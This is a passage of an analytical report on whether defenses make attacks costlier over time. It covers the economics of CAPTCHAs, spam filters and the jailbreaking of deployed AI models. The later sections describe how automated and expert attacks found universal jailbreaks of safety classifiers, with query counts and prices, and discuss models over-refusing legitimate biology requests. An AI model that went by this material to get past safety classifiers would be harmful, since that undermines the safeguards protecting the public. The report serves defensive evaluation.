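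These prices limited the value of every patch, because once hiring people was cheaper than writing software, making a puzzle harder for software no longer raised the attacker's costs. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program costing $10,000 would have to solve 20 million puzzles to break even with labor at $0.50 per thousand. Making puzzles harder for people helped only slightly. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a puzzle in which visitors had to tell cats from dogs. Within six weeks one service was offering to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price.

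AI took a long time to undercut these workers. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 agent that solved 61% of puzzles across 26 kinds at $24 per thousand, more than the most expensive human service charged in 2010. The models they tested themselves are free but slow. Counting the time lost to failures, a laptop needs about 104 seconds for each session it passes, or roughly 830 sessions and 4,000 puzzles a day. At the lowest 2010 price, hired people would have solved 4,000 puzzles for about $4. The 92.6% success rate therefore makes less difference than it seems to for an attacker who already buys cheap labor.

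### What the patches cost legitimate users

The harder puzzles also caused trouble for people. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that people often struggled with CAPTCHAs, and that non-native speakers of English were slower and made more mistakes on puzzles based on English. Audio puzzles, the usual alternative for people who can't see the picture, were especially difficult. They made up nearly 1% of all CAPTCHAs, which at eBay's volume of 14 million a week would be almost 140,000. They also gave eBay little protection, since Bursztein and colleagues mention a program that could solve more than 75% of its audio puzzles.

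Sighted users lost time solving CAPTCHAs. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* found average solving times of 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, depending on the kind of puzzle. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using reCAPTCHA v2, concluded that websites should abandon it and similar technology.

A growing burden on users is also a warning about the defense. Popular Science's *Google Is Making It Easier For You To Prove Your Humanity* described how sites kept making distorted text harder to read as computers improved, until CAPTCHAs were stopping people and letting bots through. Operators can watch for this without following AI research. If each new version makes more people fail but reduces bots' success only briefly, the patches are using up the gap between human and computer ability that the defense depends on. One bad version proves little, since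 its designers may have chosen a poor puzzle, but the same result over several versions is a reason to doubt the assumption.

### Evolution or replacement

In December 2014, Shet announced in *Are you a robot?* that reCAPTCHA would start replacing distorted text with a checkbox. The checkbox relies on *risk scoring*, in which the service estimates from cookies, browsing history and behavior whether a visitor is human, and shows a puzzle only when the estimate is uncertain. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that cookies and browsing history count heavily. A later version, reCAPTCHA v3, gives each visitor a score between 0 and 1 and lets each site decide which scores are too low. Sites often respond to a low score with a picture puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this the weakest link, because a bot that fails the scoring then gets a test it can pass.

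Two other approaches need no puzzle. With *device attestation*, hardware in a phone or computer provides cryptographic evidence that a request comes from a genuine device. *Proof of personhood* relies on a credential that each person can obtain only once, for instance after an identity check. Google was already doing something similar in 2010 by asking for confirmation by text message after several sign-ups from one internet address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts then became hard to find at any price on the underground market, where they had sold for $8 per thousand.

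One can see all this as CAPTCHAs evolving. The goal and many of the suppliers are the same, and risk scoring still relies on things that people do naturally and programs imitate badly. Song and colleagues' results give this view some support. On the same eight kinds of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 88% of the time when only the answer counted and 23.8% when its clicks and drags also had to look right.

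On the other view, a new class of defense has replaced the old one. Attestation and proof of personhood depend on genuine devices and separate identities being hard to obtain in bulk, rather than on limits to what machines can do. Better image recognition doesn't make either easier to obtain.

Attestation and proof of personhood are better described as replacements for CAPTCHAs, because defenses in the same class share an assumption, and these two don't share the one behind CAPTCHAs. Risk scoring belongs partly to each class. Checking how a visitor moves the mouse still depends on a gap between people and machines, and will probably get weaker as AI improves. Checking whether an account has years of ordinary use depends on scarcity, since even a very capable program can't create an old account today.

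The operators recovered by giving up the original assumption, but grouping all of these under "bot protection" makes them look like one defense that always recovers. The new classes need their own logs. Hired labor may again be their main test, because someone willing to solve puzzles for $2 a day might also rent out a phone or an identity.

### When a CAPTCHA only has to impose a small price

Some people who defend CAPTCHAs never expected them to keep every bot out. A puzzle can pass the price test that Motoyama and colleagues applied while still letting many bots through, and sites can save more intrusive checks, such as text messages, for those who pay to get past it. Even a tenth of a cent per puzzle may be enough to protect the comment form of a blog that few people read. Krebs on Security (2012) looked at the same labor market and called CAPTCHAs ineffective against automated sign-ups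 as long as people would solve them for pennies. The two sources agree about the facts but judge CAPTCHAs against different goals.

A CAPTCHA is an inefficient way to charge attackers, though, because it costs legitimate visitors more. If we value a person's time at $10 an hour, the 18 seconds spent on a picture puzzle are worth five cents, fifty times what an attacker paid for a solution in 2010. Free models may lower the attacker's cost further, while visitors would still spend 18 seconds on each puzzle. A CAPTCHA can still be worthwhile if bots greatly outnumber people, or if risk scoring lets nearly all real visitors skip the puzzle.

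## Checking how much leakage the defender can bear: spam filtering

A CAPTCHA can be worth having even if it lets many bots through, and email providers have long accepted that the same is true of spam filters. Spammers have found a way around each new kind of filter, filter makers have responded, and neither side looks likely to stop. Billions of people still rely on email every day, even though this history of patches and bypasses shows no convergence. Explaining why requires knowing how much harm a missed message does and how much it earns the sender, and a log of bypasses includes neither.

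### Filters, workarounds and rules for senders

The first filters used hand-written rules, such as blocking any message with certain phrases, and had the same weakness as the invented phrase filter. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularized the *Bayesian filter*, which learns from mail that people have already sorted. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If "pills" is ten times as common in spam, finding it in a message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by ten, while a word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail, such as "agenda", divides the odds by ten.

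Spammers soon exploited this arithmetic. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts that Bayesian filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Filter makers learned to detect those tricks, and spammers turned to others. According to 150sec, early spammers mostly had no reliable way to tell which tricks were getting through.

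Other defenses filter mail by its sender instead of its text. A *blacklist* records internet addresses that have sent spam, so that mail servers can refuse mail from them. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) explain that blacklists drove spammers to use *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers, while content filters drove them to vary every message and send more of them. Blacklists then caught many of the hijacked computers. Of 40,864 machines the team observed in one botnet, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Most of those were listed before the team saw them receive any orders to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half.

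More recently, providers have set rules for senders. *Sender authentication* lets a mail server check that a message comes from the domain it names. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of it for mail sent to Gmail. Since February 2024, anyone who sends Gmail users more than 5,000 messages a day has had to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscribing and stay below a limit on spam complaints (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Google set that limit at 0.3%. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says stricter enforcement, including permanent rejection of mail, began in November 2025.

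Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* gives Google's own figures on the effect. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. Unauthenticated mail is a poor proxy for spam, because many legitimate senders fixed their settings and spammers can authenticate domains too. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gives a better measure, reporting that users flagged 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. However, Google credits its new security features in general for that decline, and users can report only the scams they recognize.

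Spammers have adopted language models. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. They estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. Spammers used it to polish their English and to produce several versions of the same message.

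AI-written spam may matter less than it seems to. In 2008, the botnet that Kanich and colleagues studied was already using templates and word lists to generate a different message for every address. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, did not consider AI-written spam a worry as long as it remains text. The 51% figure also measures only the share of spam that AI writes. It doesn't measure whether those messages get past filters more often, which would be alarming.

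### What a 99.9% catch rate means

Google says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and in 2023 it said it was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If both figures are right, at most about 15 million a day get through. Spread over Gmail's 2.5 billion users, that is roughly two per person per year. Anyone who sees more than that may suspect that Google defines spam more narrowly than they do. Google also doesn't explain how it counts the messages it misses, and the 99.9% figure leaves out false positives.

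In a rare outside check, Kanich and colleagues had a botnet's pharmacy advertisements sent to their own test accounts. Gmail let about 1 in 14,600 into the inbox, Yahoo about 1 in 58,000, and Hotmail none, while a commercial filter at the team's university let through 1 in 760. These results make a 99.9% catch rate believable for bulk mail. However, they come from one campaign by a well-known botnet, which is about the easiest kind of spam to recognize.

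### A game in which both sides pay

Dalvi and colleagues modeled filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains from sorting a message correctly and loses from a mistake, and may also have to pay for the information it uses. The spammer gains when a message gets through but pays for each change made to disguise it. If x is the original message and x′ the cheapest disguise that would fool the filter, the spammer uses the disguise only when

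cost of changing x into x′ < gain from getting through

In the experiments, a spammer gained 20 units for getting a message through and lost 1 for each word added. A spammer would therefore add up to 20 innocent words, but would not disguise a message that needed 25. The filter can work even if it could never recognize the disguised message, as long as the disguise requires more words than the spammer is willing to add.

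The filter's best reply is to compute, for each incoming message, which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into it, and to add their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a mailing list's archive of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. In the results below, blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

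| Filter | Spammer's move | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary Bayesian | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Expects added words | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary Bayesian | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Expects synonyms | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The spammer's first move completely defeated the ordinary filter, and one response from the defender restored it. Dalvi and colleagues then let the two sides keep playing. In the contest over added words, the words that the spammer used heavily became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, then used them again once they looked innocent. The filter's performance alternated between two levels indefinitely, but in every round it did much better than an ordinary filter would have.

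A log of that game would record a bypass after every patch and no rise in the spammer's costs, even though the filter was worth running throughout. In the model, though, each side knows the other's costs and methods, which real spammers and filter makers can only guess.

The experiment also shows that a defender's tolerance for leaks depends on how harmful false positives are. When Dalvi and colleagues made blocking a legitimate message 1,000 times as bad as missing spam, the ordinary filter let through 165 of the unaltered spam messages instead of 94, and blocked one legitimate message instead of two. Letting through 71 more spam messages is reasonable if it saves one important message. The researchers call a single missed spam message "a relatively insignificant event" and the loss of a legitimate one potentially disastrous.

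### What a spam message earns

Spammers send so much because each message earns almost nothing. To measure how little, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed links in some of its spam to point to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Over 26 days the botnet sent 347.6 million of the altered pharmacy advertisements. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to place orders, which totaled $2,731.88.

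The spammer's profit on each message is

delivery rate × purchase rate × revenue per sale − cost of sending

The delivery rate was 23.8%, the purchase rate was 28 in 82.7 million, and the average order was $97.57. Multiplying these gives $7.86 in sales per million messages sent. Spammers usually worked on commission for the store, so about half of that, $3.93, would have gone to the sender.

Hiring someone to send the messages cost almost $80 per million at the time, so anyone paying that price would have lost a lot of money. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners were sending the advertisements themselves, at a much lower cost that outsiders could not measure. The table covers several possible costs and shows what happens if better filtering halves the delivery rate.

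| Cost per million messages | Profit per million | Profit with delivery halved |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | −$76.07 | −$78.04 |
| $3 | $0.93 | −$1.04 |
| $1 | $2.93 | $0.96 |
| $0.10 | $3.83 | $1.86 |

A filter that lets through half as much spam as before puts a sender with costs of $3 out of business, but a sender with costs of 10 cents loses only about half the profit and will probably carry on. Kanich and colleagues thought the real profit margin might be small enough to make spammers vulnerable to new defenses. They also warned against applying their figures to other campaigns, and 28 sales is few enough that a campaign averaging anywhere from about 19 to 40 could have produced that number by chance.

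Spammers who remain in business can make up for lost deliveries by sending more. If sending a million messages costs $1, a spammer whose delivery rate is halved can send two million instead of one and still take in $3.93, but profit falls from $2.93 to $1.93. Better filters can therefore increase the volume of spam sent while making it less profitable, so volume is a poor measure of whether filters work.

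### Attacking the business behind the spam

Defenders have also tried to stop spam at its source. On November 11, 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian hosting company, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into its customers. McColo hosted machines that controlled several major botnets. Spamhaus, which runs blacklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, while other reports of the decline ranged from 5% to 90%.

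Much of that disagreement reflects where people measured spam. Spamhaus suggested that the low figures came from places that counted spam only after blacklists had removed some of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, the mail blocked by blacklists fell by more than spam as a whole. The shutdown had mainly removed spam that was already easy to block, so people's inboxes improved less than the headlines implied.

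An industry expert quoted in Schneier's *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* expected spam volumes to recover about a week after the firm was disconnected. According to Martin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), they began rising after two weeks but took four months to return to their old level. If spam fell by 60% and then climbed back steadily over those four months, the shutdown prevented about five weeks' worth of spam. That is a good result from disconnecting one company if the goal was delay.

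Later shutdowns reduced spam for less time. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after one hosting company went offline in 2009, and in two days after another. Defenders then disabled several botnets, but spammers bought or rented others. Spammers had probably learned from McColo, since Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) had already reported signs that they were building sturdier botnets. But McColo was the biggest such shutdown up to then, so the faster recoveries don't prove that spammers had become harder to disrupt.

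A better target is something spammers can't replace quickly. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced nearly a billion links from three months of spam and bought goods from the advertised shops to see which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

A good target must be hard to replace as well as concentrated. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web domains, but a spammer could get new domains elsewhere for less than a dollar each. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks and required a bank to accept a risky customer. Four months later, many of the shops were still using the same banks. Those that had switched had almost always moved to another bank the team had already identified.

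Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks. They expected political difficulties, and their study measured how few banks there were but did not test the effect of refusing payments. In the profit formula, though, blocking payment reduces revenue to zero for every message, including those that filters miss. It also works without better filters and adds no false positives.

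### When 99.9% is not enough

This worked because a missed spam message does very little harm. The same catch rate can be far too low for a different kind of attack. Suppose two defenses each stop 99.9% of attempts. One faces a million spam messages, each of which wastes ten cents' worth of somebody's time if it gets through. The other faces ten attempts at something catastrophic, such as using an AI model to help build a weapon, and each success would do a billion dollars of damage.

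| | Spam | Catastrophic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Expected successes | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Harm per success | $0.10 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm | $100 | $10 million |

The second defense will probably stop all ten attempts, so its record will look perfect, but its expected harm is still 100,000 times the first defense's. To bring its expected harm down to $100, it could miss only one attempt in 100 million.

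The comparison also makes the second defense look better than it is, because attackers may keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, about 700 independent attempts give them an even chance of succeeding at least once. Someone planning a catastrophe may put far more work into each attempt than a spammer would, so a catch rate measured on ordinary attacks may not apply. If the defense stopped only half of the ten serious attempts, the expected harm would be $5 billion.

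Before accepting leaks, a defender should estimate the harm from the worst single attack that could get through, as well as the average harm. Spam filtering's history is reassuring only for defenses whose failures are small, separate and recoverable.

### Targeted phishing

Some email attacks don't meet those conditions. In *phishing*, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, often to steal a password. In one targeted form, business email compromise, the criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money. One success may bring in more than Storm's pharmacy advertisements earned during the whole of Kanich and colleagues' study.

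The profit formula gives a different answer for targeted messages. Suppose that researching and writing one costs $5, half of them arrive, one in 500 of those succeeds, and each success brings in $50,000. With these invented figures, the attacker makes an average profit of $45 per message, and halving delivery still leaves a healthy $20. The filter would have to keep delivery below 5% to make the attack unprofitable, and even then a company could lose $50,000 to any message that got through.

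Filters also have less evidence against someone who sends only a dozen carefully researched messages. Blacklists depend on addresses that have already sent spam, complaint rates depend on many recipients, and Google's bulk-sender rules start at 5,000 messages a day, so such a sender may never trigger any of them. Authentication helps against a criminal who forges a supplier's exact domain, but not against one who has taken over the supplier's real account.

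Language models could matter more here than in bulk spam, because writing a convincing message to one person used to take work. If AI cut the cost in the example from $5 to 50 cents, the filter would have to let through less than 0.5% of messages instead of less than 5%. The Columbia study found that about 14% of these attacks used AI by April 2025, a smaller share than in ordinary spam, but Shein reports that the share was rising.

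As with bulk spam, some of the best protection is outside the filter. A company that confirms every change of bank details by calling a number it already has can stop a fraudulent payment even when the message looks perfect. Each call takes a few minutes, which is too long to spend on a pharmacy advertisement but worthwhile when the possible loss is $50,000.

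## Measuring whether attacks are getting more expensive: jailbreaks of deployed AI models

Outsiders can find out what it costs to send spam or solve a CAPTCHA, because spammers pay other people to do both. Researchers who want to know how hard an AI model is to jailbreak usually have to attack it themselves and record the effort.

Jailbreaking deployed models took very little effort at first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users shared prompts that got past its safeguards. OpenAI blocked popular ones, and within days or weeks users posted new versions that worked. Timm, Struppek and colleagues explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that companies still patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. Copying one word for word is therefore less likely to succeed, but the technique behind it can work again in a new form. The invented phrase filter had a similar history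 of patches and bypasses for the same reason.

That early record alone would indicate no convergence. Some companies have since put safety classifiers around their models, and attacks on those models have begun to take much longer.

### Four versions of one classifier system

Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked users' requests and another checked the model's answers. Anthropic generated the training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with synthesizing tightly controlled chemicals.

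According to Anthropic, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The company also offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) puts the participants' combined effort at about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. For an attacker who needs only one reliable jailbreak, the 3,700 hours matters more than the 4.4% success rate.

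Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the defense in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, starting with their own rebuild of the original design. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers called an attack a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

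| Version | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Attempts per flaw | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| The same in two stages, cheap then expensive | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
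| January 2026 version | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic traced part of the original version's weakness to judging requests and answers separately. A single classifier that reads each answer alongside the request addresses that cause instead of blocking individual attacks, and it doubled the number of attempts per flaw. It also needed 50% more computing, so the next two versions mostly aimed to reduce that. The January version begins with a *probe*, a simple calculation on internal activity the model has already produced. The probe adds almost no computing, so Anthropic can run it on every conversation and send only the most suspicious 5.5% or so to a larger classifier.

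The last rise in the table, from 114,000 attempts per flaw to 198,000, could easily be due to chance. At the two-stage version's rate, testers would have found 1.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and they found one.

The time successful attackers needed has not risen steadily either. Testers found four universal jailbreaks of the original design, which took 27 hours each on average, and one of its successor, which took 100 hours. High-risk flaws in the two-stage version took 33 hours to find on average, and the only one found in the January version took 30 hours.

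But those figures leave out the testers who failed. Testers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the January version, 58 times as long as the successful attacker did. Someone hiring a team to break it would have to pay for all of that time, since nobody can know in advance who will succeed. The fairest way to compare versions is by total effort per flaw found, which has at least doubled since the original version.

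Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards before it tested the two-stage version, so the testers' task was not quite the same throughout. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak of that version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss flaws that better-equipped attackers will find.

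Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. This lost accuracy makes it harder for an attack to succeed, because a recipe with wrong steps may be worthless. But Timm and colleagues cite more recent research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable, so defenders can't count on it.

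### An automated attack and its two prices

In February 2026, AISI researchers reported a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The Anthropic classifiers were those protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 27, 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the January version on that model's traffic on December 1, so the attack probably beat an earlier version. If so, it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the new one.

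AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (Davies and colleagues) reports that the attack took 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. These low prices cover only the queries. The attack took months to develop, and the paper reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. The companies had also exempted AISI's accounts from bans. An ordinary customer who triggered the classifiers that often would probably have lost access long before finishing the attack.

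If the several weeks of work cost $15,000 in salary, the first jailbreak would cost $15,330 and each later one $330. The higher price determines whether a newcomer can afford to start, and the lower one determines how long a patch will hold off someone who already has the software, so a log that contains only one will mislead readers who need the other. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added countermeasures aimed at this attack. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries, which would raise the lower price by making it hard to send hundreds of thousands of queries unnoticed.

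### What the safeguards cost users

Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. The January version adds about 1% to the running cost and refuses 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. If the measurements are comparable, more than nine-tenths of the drop came from better training or tuning of the old design, not from the new design. The January version also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

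The burden on users rose sharply again with Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, because tests showed it could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Users who asked about symptoms or lab results often got an answer from a weaker model. In August 2026, after Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, the number of biology requests diverted this way fell by about 85%. Fable 5 still doesn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their work.

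False positives therefore fall while a company refines a classifier for one model, then jump when a more capable model makes missed harmful requests more dangerous. Anyone comparing how much effort attacks on Fable 5 take should also note which biology classifier was in place. Anthropic checked that the narrower classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but its boundary is closer to them, so a result from July may not hold for September.

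### Timing an expert

AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a fortyfold rise in that time for biological misuse, from 10 minutes to over seven hours.

In the 10-minute test the experts used a jailbreak that was already public, while in the seven-hour test they had to invent one. The tests therefore compare the time needed to apply a known jailbreak with the time needed to discover a new one. Once the new jailbreak became public, and until the company fixed it, an attacker might again need only minutes. Still, there was real progress, since known attacks were enough to break the first model but not the second.

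AISI doesn't name the two models, and some of the difference between them may come from the companies rather than the dates. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Davies said that the latest models from different companies took experts from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak, a tenfold spread among models of roughly the same age. He called expert time a "pretty rough metric".

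The experts' experience and tools also change between tests. AISI needed six hours for its cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in 2026, compared with the earlier seven, but this doesn't show that progress had stopped, because the requests were in a different category and the team had more practice and better tools by then. To find out whether GPT-5.5 was harder to break, AISI would need to have today's team attack the older model again with the same kind of request. If the team now needed only two hours for the older model, six hours for GPT-5.5 would be a threefold rise.

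We also can't infer much about ordinary criminals from how long experts take. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours but hasn't published a figure for how much longer. If a safeguard exists mainly to stop novices, how often they fail may matter more than how long an expert takes.

### Putting a price on a search

FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard, automates the search for attacks to try to keep the cost from depending on any one team. Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then assembled 500 more. In July 2026, they ran the attacks on requests from five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

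| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-built attacks | Average price of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; above about $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an attacker with the expert's judgment would need to try about a twelfth as many to find a universal one.

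The dollar figures are less solid than the ranking. The price is roughly the cost of one query, multiplied by the number of attacks tried before one succeeds and the number of queries needed to test each attack. A company could therefore double the price of a jailbreak by doubling what it charges per query, without improving its safeguards. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the estimate is a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not a market price.

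Even for one model and one kind of request, the price depends on how one imagines the attacker. Finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs:

- $24 if one divides everything FAR.AI spent by the number of jailbreaks it found
- $206 for an attacker who wants only one and drops unpromising attacks early
- $954 for an attacker who tests every attack in full.

The ranking of the four models stays the same under every method, but the ranking of subjects changes. Grok 4.5 is weakest against cyber requests, at $24. Under the $206 method, however, it is weaker against chemical requests, at $102, and cyber is the best protected of the four areas where FAR.AI found any jailbreaks. One likely reason is that the $206 method gives less weight to jailbreaks that nearly duplicate one another.

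The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit that reflects how much random searching FAR.AI did without success. The same limit applies wherever the search found nothing, including biology requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On this measure, Grok's biology safeguards are indistinguishable from Fable 5's, although the two may differ greatly.

The limit also covers only random combinations of fixed attacks, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses. AISI had spent $330 on queries for an attack of that kind against an earlier Claude model. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts had developed one in six hours, which would cost $1,200 at $200 an hour. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI ran its tests, or a skilled person may be able to find jailbreaks that a random search can't.

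### Counting the attacker's computing

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) try to measure the effort that attack success rates leave out. They add up all the computing an attack uses, including that of any AI model that helps write the prompts, and record how much is needed for half of the harmful requests to succeed.

They used this to compare three sizes of one open model. An attack that requires access to the model's inner workings needed 20 times as much computing against the largest model as against the smallest. A much simpler attack, which reuses ready-made templates, needed only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose either, so 2.8 times is the better estimate of how much security the larger size added. Extra training didn't always make attacks harder. In another family of models, the template attack needed less computing after each of the last two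 stages of training, even though the final stage produces the version people normally use.

Measuring attacks by the computing they use makes very different attacks comparable, but it leaves out the attacker's skill and the risk of a ban. It can also make trivial amounts of computing look important. Even the most demanding attack took at most ten hours on a single chip for 200 requests, or three minutes each. A defense that doubled that time would deter few attackers. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested small open models without separate classifiers, so their figures don't carry over to a product like Fable 5.

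*TRACE* (2026) proposes a simpler ratio, which divides the average effort per request by the share of requests that succeed:

cost per success = average effort ÷ attack success rate

If attackers send 20 messages per request on average and succeed on 40% of requests, each success takes an average of 50 messages. If an undefended version of the model takes 5 messages per success, the defense makes attackers send ten times as many. Unlike the hours that successful testers spent, this figure includes the effort spent on failures. But when no attack succeeds, the figure is infinite even if the attackers gave up after one message, so a defense's developers could get a perfect score by testing it badly.

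### Releases that lost ground

Models can get harder to attack overall without each new model being harder to attack than the last. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from insults to malware. In an automated search, an AI model kept rewriting its prompts in response to refusals. In a persuasion test, it had one try at rewording each request to make it more convincing. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful.

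| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods, share of attempts that succeeded | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Both methods, share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Automated search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Automated search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

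Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, had the worst overall result. Fable 5 had the best, but in the automated search it did better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it answered less often. Its lead almost disappears if one counts only the attempts it answered.

Refusals stop attacks for as long as they stay in place. But a model that refuses broadly also turns away legitimate users, which puts pressure on the company to relax the refusals, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. If the model is no harder to jailbreak when it does answer, relaxing the refusals removes most of the protection. A log should therefore include the attack success rate both for all attempts and for those the model answered.

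Refusals can't explain the difference in persuasion, because Fable 5.1 did about 14 times worse than Fable 5 even among answered attempts. Some of that may be because Franco used a newer AI model to attack Fable 5.1, and one-shot persuasion depends heavily on how well the attacking model writes. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size. A stronger attacker can't explain why Fable 5.1 did better on child safety, where the automated search succeeded 5.5% of the time, down from 10.2% for Fable 5. The release seems to have strengthened some safeguards and weakened others.

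Franco's tests don't include all the filters and monitoring of a released product, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. The results are also compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because most of Franco's requests fall outside the weapons and hacking categories that Anthropic guards most closely. In cybersecurity, fewer than 1.2% of attempts succeeded against each Fable model.

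The results for Grok are similarly mixed. Ten of the expert-built attacks were universal for biology requests to Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Testers can sometimes catch such losses before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that rarely refused requests in one biology-misuse test when its classifiers were off, though earlier models had refused without them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The model had refused throughout with all safeguards on, so testing only the complete product would have missed the problem. But the early version would rarely have refused an attacker who got past the classifiers.

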